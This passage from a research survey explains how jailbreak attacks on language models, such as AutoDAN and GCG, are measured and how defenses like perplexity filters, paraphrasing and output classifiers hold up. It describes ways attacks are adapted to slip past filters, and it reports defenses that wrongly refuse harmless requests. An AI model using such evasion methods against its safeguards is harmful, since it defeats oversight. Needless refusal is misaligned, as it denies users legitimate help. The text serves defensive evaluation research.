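When a language model is the judge, the success rate depends on its instructions. In the table, the rate from the same GPT-4 judge fell from 14.5% to 1.0% when its instructions were cut to a question about whether the text was harmful. Agreement with human labels can also be misleading. A small classifier flagged only one in 200 of GPT-4's answers, yet it agreed with the human labels on 87.5% of them, more than string matching did, because most attacks on GPT-4 failed.

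Later work found the same instability on a larger scale. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges on 596 answers that people had labeled. It reports each judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that really were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that it flagged). Together they give the error in the success rate:

reported rate ÷ true rate = recall ÷ precision

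A classifier built for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so the success rate it gave for those answers was about 17% too high. Three chat models had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65, and the one with the lowest recall would miss more than 90% of the true successes.

Errors that large can distort comparisons between attacks, because they may not affect every attack equally. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,442 human-verified answers, found that automated judges did little better than chance on average and significantly overestimated success. An attack can then appear to improve because the judge wrongly marks more of its answers as successful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that jailbreak developers exaggerate their attacks' effectiveness more often than not, and attributes this to the lack of a standard benchmark.

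### When a compliant opening leads nowhere

AutoDAN and GCG both optimize for a compliant opening, on the assumption that the rest of the answer will comply too. Sicheng Zhu, AutoDAN's first author, later tested that assumption with colleagues at Meta in *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024), which sorted failed attacks into refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers. If asked for a poem in praise of pineapple pizza, a model might write "Sure, here is a poem in praise of pineapple pizza" and stop, which is incomplete, or go on to praise apple pie, which is unfaithful.

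They ran GCG on four models and labeled 800 answers by hand. Making the target opening more likely reduced refusals, but incomplete and unfaithful answers replaced them, and more than 80% of attacks still failed. The same thing happened when they wrote the opening into the model's answer and let it continue. No optimizer can produce the opening more reliably than that, so the failures came from the objective of eliciting that opening.

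Common judges often missed these failures. On Google's Gemma 2, where people found a success rate of about 10%, existing judges put it as high as nearly 40%. Zhu, Amos and colleagues therefore wrote stricter instructions for a Llama 3.1 judge, which agreed with the human labels 91.8% of the time on average. They then used it to score AutoDAN on 50 AdvBench requests, with the usual target response and with replacement openings:

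| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Success with new openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.3% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 57.2% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.2% | 34.5% | 28.3% | 32.1% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 1.4% | 8.8% | 38.8% | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.7% | 9.2% | 6.9% | 64.2% | 36.0% |

String matching reliably excludes only refusals from the successes it counts. On Gemma 2, it could have given a success rate of about 91% for an attack that actually worked 19.7% of the time.

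Reported success rates can also understate the risk, so a low rate with the standard target response is poor evidence of safety. On Llama 3, AutoDAN succeeded 5.2% of the time with that response, but the same optimizer reached 77.9% when the target response had a different opening. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2025) report a similar jump for GCG on Llama 3, from 14% to 80%, in the version of *AdvPrefix* that NeurIPS published. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, from the same year, scores whole answers instead of using a fixed opening. This change doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 and raised success against a defense called circuit breakers from 2% to 50%.

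AdvPrefix tested AutoDAN differently from the original experiments. It had AutoDAN write a whole 200-token prompt for each request, with no request in front of it. The prompt could therefore drift off the subject, which may explain many of the unfaithful answers. GCG, with whole prompts of 40 tokens and the usual opening, did better than AutoDAN on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and worse on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

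### What "interpretable" means

The AutoDAN paper's title calls the attack interpretable. This partly means that a person can read the suffix, which the low perplexity on Vicuna supports. Zhu and colleagues also mean that reading a suffix can tell us why it works, a claim that needs other evidence.

Zhu et al. sort example suffixes from Vicuna-7B into two strategies. Some shift the setting, for instance to a fictional world, another language or a piece of code. Others add many instructions about format, sources or style. *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (Wei et al., 2023) had proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, which match these strategies. One is that safety training covers fewer situations than the rest of a model's training, so an unusual setting may fall outside it. The other is that a model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests,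 and enough detailed instructions may lead it to comply.

The resemblance is striking because AutoDAN generates its suffixes without copying existing jailbreaks. But Zhu and colleagues chose the examples, and they don't report how many suffixes fit neither strategy. Even the examples contain text that neither strategy explains. One suffix sets the request in a futuristic city, then adds a mock editor's note that forbids illegal content and a reply that accepts the rule. The suffix's success could be due to the city, the note, the reply or some accident of wording.

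A causal test would remove or reword one part of a suffix at a time and measure the success rate again. It would also help to count the same strategies in ordinary text that Vicuna writes after a request, because the readability objective alone might produce phrases such as "in a fictional setting".

### Whether readable suffixes transfer better

Zhu and colleagues' results on Vicuna and Azure suggest that readable suffixes transfer better to new requests and models, but readability isn't the only difference between AutoDAN and GCG. GCG's suffixes had 20 tokens, while AutoDAN's could be longer, and length can greatly affect success rates. When Zhu, Amos and colleagues doubled GCG's suffixes to 40 tokens, its success rate on Llama 2 rose from 13.0% to 26.1%, although they tested the suffixes on the requests used to optimize them, not on new ones.

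GCG may also fit its training request too closely. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG suffixes with a poor score on the target response worked on 71.3% of other requests, and that better-optimized ones transferred less well. It attributes this to long optimization exploiting details of one request, while less optimized suffixes rely on something more general. AutoDAN's preference for natural text limits how closely it can fit a request, so its suffixes could transfer better for this reason even if readability plays no direct part.

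Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models. They generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four small open models, and tried them on the other requests. They then computed each model's refusal direction, which is its average internal activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. A suffix's "push" is how far it moves the activation back along that direction:

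push = (activation without suffix · refusal direction) − (activation with suffix · refusal direction)

Suffixes with a larger push transferred better, and requests less far along the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained at most about 5% of the variation in success.

The suffixes Ball and colleagues tested were all gibberish, so text can transfer well without a readable strategy. A suffix that sets up a fictional setting might work by producing the same push as the gibberish. If so, the fictional setting would be an accurate description of the suffix but wouldn't explain why it transfers. Because Ball and colleagues didn't test readable suffixes, their results can't show whether AutoDAN's suffixes have a larger push than GCG's. Comparing AutoDAN and GCG suffixes of equal length, with equal scores on the target response,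 would show whether readability itself helps.

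## How to test a defense against readable attacks

A defense that refuses every prompt stops every attack, so a low attack success rate means little unless the tester also reports the share of ordinary requests the defense blocks. With a perplexity filter, both numbers depend on the threshold. A tester should therefore choose the threshold using ordinary prompts before running any attack.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary prompts

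Zhu and colleagues used Vicuna-13B to measure the perplexity of more than 20,000 user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The median was 126. They set the filter's threshold at 884, which flags 10% of these prompts, and then ran their universal suffixes through the filter. Each cell below gives the success rate on new requests without and with the filter, followed by the average suffix perplexity.

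| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96.4% → 0% (287,884) | 96.0% → 0% (615,979) | 100% → 0% (8,603) |
| GCG-reg | 86.9% → 21.1% (1,143) | 87.2% → 69.6% (287) | 94.0% → 78.7% (484) |
| AutoDAN | 88.0% → 88.0% (12) | 89.3% → 89.3% (42) | 95.5% → 95.5% (63) |

The perplexity filter stops all GCG attacks but no AutoDAN attacks. It blocks most of the otherwise successful GCG-reg attacks on Vicuna. But it lets most of them through on Guanaco and Pythia, where their average perplexity is below the threshold, so the filter was already weak on those two models without AutoDAN.

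A false positive rate of 10% is too high for a filter that blocks whatever it flags. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the filter blocks about 100 harmless prompts for every attack it could catch. Zhu and colleagues suggest sending flagged prompts to further checks, such as manual review, but at this threshold reviewers would have to read about a tenth of all prompts.

The false positive rate also depends on the scoring model. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, then tested the filter on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. With ten-token windows, the filter flagged about 2.5% of them when it used ChatGLM for scoring and 16% when it used Guanaco. The average over five models was about 9%, and Jain and colleagues considered dropping one ordinary prompt in ten untenable.

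The language of the prompt matters even more. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the scoring model with counts of how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of mostly English text. The resulting filter rejected one of 300 harmful HarmBench requests in English, but 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish. Because the filter responds to wording rather than harm, it would probably reject ordinary German and Finnish prompts about as often. A threshold therefore needs testing on the languages and kinds of prompt that a system's users send.

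### Whether every perplexity filter fails

The perplexity filter would have to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that "no perplexity filter can effectively defend against AutoDAN". Their evidence supports this only for filters that flag high perplexity, on the three models they tested.

AutoDAN scored ordinary prompts whole but scored suffixes as continuations of a request. The request makes a suffix's tokens easier to predict, so part of the gap between the suffixes' perplexity of 12 and the ordinary prompts' 126 comes from the measurement. The scoring model, Vicuna-13B, is also closely related to Vicuna-7B, which wrote those suffixes, and this may have lowered their perplexity. It can't explain the whole gap, though, because suffixes written by Pythia, which is unrelated to Vicuna, still averaged 63.

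Llama 2 is a clearer exception. Zhu and colleagues report no filtered success rates for it, but AutoDAN's best setting on this model produced suffixes with an average perplexity of 769 and a standard deviation of 576, so perhaps a third of them would exceed the threshold of 884. Suffixes from the lower-perplexity settings would pass the filter more often, but they worked on only about one new request in ten. A filter would therefore probably block some of AutoDAN's otherwise successful attacks on a model with stronger safety training.

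The trade-off also suggests a filter that Zhu and colleagues didn't try, one that flags text for being too predictable. At the perplexity threshold that flags 90% of ordinary prompts, at least 60% of AutoDAN's attacks still succeed, so most of the successful suffixes have lower perplexity than nine in ten ordinary prompts. Such a filter would catch those suffixes and only a tenth of ordinary prompts. It probably wouldn't work for long, since raising a text's perplexity to an ordinary level is much easier than lowering it. But this example shows that AutoDAN's suffixes were not typical user text, and that a defense can stop an attack but fail against its successors.

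### Adapting the attack to the defense

An attacker who knows about a defense will change the attack to get around it. AutoDAN does this to perplexity filters by adding perplexity, the quantity they measure, to GCG's objective. If AutoDAN fails against some other defense, that is weak evidence that the defense works until someone has adapted AutoDAN to it too.

A defense can look stronger than it is if the tester adapts the attack in only one way. When Jain and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG, their windowed filter still caught most of the suffixes. Shortening the suffixes from 20 tokens to ten raised the share that passed the filter from about 20% to 32%, and raised the attack's success rate without the filter from 32% to 52%.

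Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, made adapted attacks easier to study by removing any dispute about what counts as harmful. They declared an answer unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid the word, added further defenses, and measured how often each system kept the word out of its answers:

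| Defense | Against GCG suffixes | Against an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% to 24.2% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 99.6% to 100% | 10.2% to 37.5% |
| Further training on GCG suffixes | 100% | 0% to 8.7% |

The ranges cover the three models. All three defenses looked nearly perfect until they were tested against an attack adapted to them, even though they only had to enforce a ban on a single word.

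Kim and colleagues padded the prompt with ordinary text, which lowered its average perplexity well below that of natural prompts. This rules out filters that average perplexity over the whole prompt, but not filters that score short windows.

Boreiko and colleagues tested a perplexity filter that scored eight tokens at a time, with a lenient threshold that let 99.9% of ordinary text through. The original GCG attack almost never passed. They then adapted five attacks to the filter and ran them on ten models. The strongest was a random search that starts from a hand-written template. Its success rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B and from 89% to 82% on average. With a stricter threshold that let 95% of ordinary text through, the same attack succeeded about 25% of the time on Llama-2-7B. A perplexity filter can therefore reduce the success of adapted attacks, but the larger reduction came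 with 50 times as many false alarms.

The filter also increases the computation an attack needs. On 50 requests, the median rose about 1.5 times when the attack adapted to the token-pair filter and about sevenfold when it adapted to a filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity. The success rate was 62% in both cases, compared with 90% without a filter.

Researchers disagree about how much a defense gains by making attacks take this extra computation. Jain and colleagues argue that computation is the right limit on an attacker because attacks on text already require so much of it, and that a defense that greatly increases the requirement has value. Boreiko and colleagues reply that computationally demanding attacks give a false sense of security, because testers run out of computing budget and mistake their failure to break the defense for robustness. The second argument is stronger for universal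 suffixes, because an attacker can run the search once and reuse the result.

A model retrained on known suffixes should also be tested with a fresh search for new ones. Li and Liu (2025) did this in *Logit-Gap Steering*, using their own fast method that finds mostly readable suffixes without gradients. They fine-tuned two models on four suffixes and then searched again. The new suffixes succeeded 56.2% of the time on the model with 0.5 billion parameters and never on the one with 7 billion, which refused only 1.7% of harmless requests. The larger model's result is better than any in the Purple Problem, but it comes from one training setup and one search method. A report of zero successes should also give the sample size, since zero successes in 25 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

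### Defenses that do not depend on readability

Several defenses don't depend on whether a suffix looks natural. Some rewrite or perturb the prompt to try to break whatever makes the suffix work, and others check the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues didn't test AutoDAN against defenses that rewrite or perturb the prompt, and left that to future work.

Later results labeled "AutoDAN" don't fill this gap. The "AutoDan" that Boreiko and colleagues tested and the AutoDAN that Li and Liu discuss are both a different attack, by Liu et al. The best available evidence comes from GCG and from readable attacks other than Zhu et al.'s.

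Paraphrasing works well against gibberish suffixes. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each prompt, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. But paraphrasing does much less for a model that seldom refuses. On Alpaca-7B, which answered 95% of harmful requests without any suffix, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%. It fell below 95% because ChatGPT sometimes declined to paraphrase a harmful request, which Jain and colleagues see as a possible second benefit. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%.

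To limit that loss, Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags. This makes sense for gibberish, but if the detector is a perplexity filter, a readable suffix passes it and never reaches the paraphraser.

In one experiment, randomly splitting words into unusual tokens cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of requests with no suffix from 6% to 11%. A defense can weaken the model's refusals, so a test should always include requests with no suffix.

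It is hard to predict how rewording will affect a readable suffix. A good paraphrase will preserve an attack that works through its meaning, such as by setting up a fictional scene, but will break one that depends on its exact wording. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for both outcomes in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*. They attacked Llama-3-8B through three defenses, including SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt.

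| Defense | GCG | COLD-Attack | Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 35% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 26% | 87% |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 1% | 99% |
| Paraphrasing | 12% | 4% | 98% |

COLD-Attack is an earlier gradient method that, like AutoDAN, rewards fluent text. Most of its successful attacks still worked against the perplexity filter, but almost none worked against the other two defenses, so its suffixes seem to have depended on exact wording. Xiu and colleagues' own attack got past all three defenses. They attribute this to its short suffixes, which keep their meaning when reworded.

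The newer attack's near-perfect success rates may be too high, because success was scored on the same five qualities that the attack uses to choose its target responses. Even so, they are a reason not to generalize from COLD-Attack. Paraphrasing and perturbation stop some fluent attacks but not others, and only a direct test would show whether they stop AutoDAN.

Checking the answer avoids the question of style. Li and Liu applied Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content, to the answers of 13 models. They compared their own suffixes with GCG's and with random text. They tried eight suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked.

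| Defense | Random text | GCG | Li and Liu's suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 64.7% | 76.9% |
| Perplexity filter | 52.7% | 1.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 on the answer | 6.1% | 8.5% | 17.5% |

The classifier blocked 52% to 56% of answers whichever kind of suffix produced them, so readability gave no advantage. Li and Liu's suffixes still succeeded on 17.5% of requests, about twice as often as GCG's. Li and Liu attribute the lead to variety, since their eight suffixes tended to fail on different requests. Without a defense and with only one try per request, all three methods succeeded about 31% of the time. The number of tries should therefore be reported with any success rate, because an attacker needs only one try to work.

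The perplexity filter in this experiment scored the whole prompt. Li and Liu suggest that scoring only the suffix might catch more attacks. Zhu and colleagues had already used such a filter, and AutoDAN's suffixes passed it.

An answer check can't be more accurate than its definition of harm. In the Purple Problem the definition is exact, so deleting every answer that contains "purple" is a perfect defense, but real definitions are much less precise. Kim and colleagues filtered Llama 2's answers to SQuAD, a set of harmless reading-comprehension questions, with the classifier that HarmBench uses to judge attacks. The classifier rejected 64.3% of the answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Some output filters can also slow a system down because they have to process a complete answer before the user sees any of it.

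### Counting wrongly refused requests

Ordinary prompts such as those in ShareGPT rarely resemble attacks, so they can miss a common failure of defenses that look for harmful content, which is refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the question contains the word "kill". Bang An, Sicheng Zhu, Furong Huang and three colleagues built the PHTest test set to measure such refusals. Four of the six also worked on AutoDAN. PHTest has 3,260 "pseudo-harmful" prompts, according to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), compared with 250 safe prompts in XSTest, an earlier set that people wrote by hand.

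A defense can look good on one test set and bad on another. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) compared several defenses that retrain Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the defenses against two readable attacks, their own TRIAL, which draws the model into an ethical dilemma over several turns, and PAP, which uses persuasion. They also measured wrong refusals on two test sets and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

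| Defense | TRIAL succeeds | PAP succeeds | XSTest refused | PHTest refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 61% |
| Circuit breakers | 13% | 14% | 2% | 58% | 53% |
| RATIONAL | 3% | 0% | 25% | 77% | 41% |
| RepBend | 20% | 2% | 9% | 2% | 62% |
| ERR + MM | 0% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 51% |

Circuit breakers appear to reduce wrong refusals from 7% to 2% on XSTest, but they raise them from 3% to 58% on PHTest, which is a larger set. A developer who reported only the XSTest result would mislead readers about how often the defense refuses harmless requests. RATIONAL stops nearly all the attacks, but it refuses 77% of PHTest requests and lowers the MMLU score by 20 points.

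RepBend, by contrast, leaves ordinary use almost unchanged but lets one in five TRIAL attacks succeed. ERR + MM, a version of Chua and colleagues' own defense, looks best on attacks and refusals together, though it lowers the MMLU score by ten points. Because Chua and colleagues trained it on conversations from TRIAL, its result on PAP is more informative than its 0% attack success rate on TRIAL.

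The comparison doesn't include AutoDAN or any defense that uses perplexity. It still matters when choosing a replacement for a perplexity filter, because a defense that evaluates content can block far more than 10% of legitimate requests, the rate that made the filter unattractive.

### Testing a deployed system

Boreiko and colleagues note that NVIDIA, in the documentation for its guardrail software, recommends a perplexity filter for production use. Commercial systems are harder for outsiders to test because they usually combine such checks with a model whose weights are secret. AutoDAN needs gradients, so outsiders have to optimize suffixes on an open model and hope that the suffixes also work on the commercial one.

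Zhu and colleagues tested their perplexity filter in front of Azure's own filters. The added filter stopped every GCG prompt and two-thirds of the GCG-reg prompts but none of AutoDAN's, so AutoDAN's success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not change.

More recent commercial models may be harder to attack this way. Li and Liu sent suffixes from small open models to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and 5.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding only "Sure, here's" to the request worked 4.0% of the time, and the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

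A low transfer rate is weak evidence of a strong defense because the attacker may know too little about the model. Li and Liu's search needs the model's scores for every possible next token. When they limited it to the top 20 tokens, as a commercial interface might, its first choice matched that of the full search on at most 18% of prompts. Developers can see all the scores from their own models, so they can run AutoDAN directly on the model, adapt it to the surrounding filters and classifiers, and publish the attack's success rate together with the share of harmless requests that the whole system refuses.
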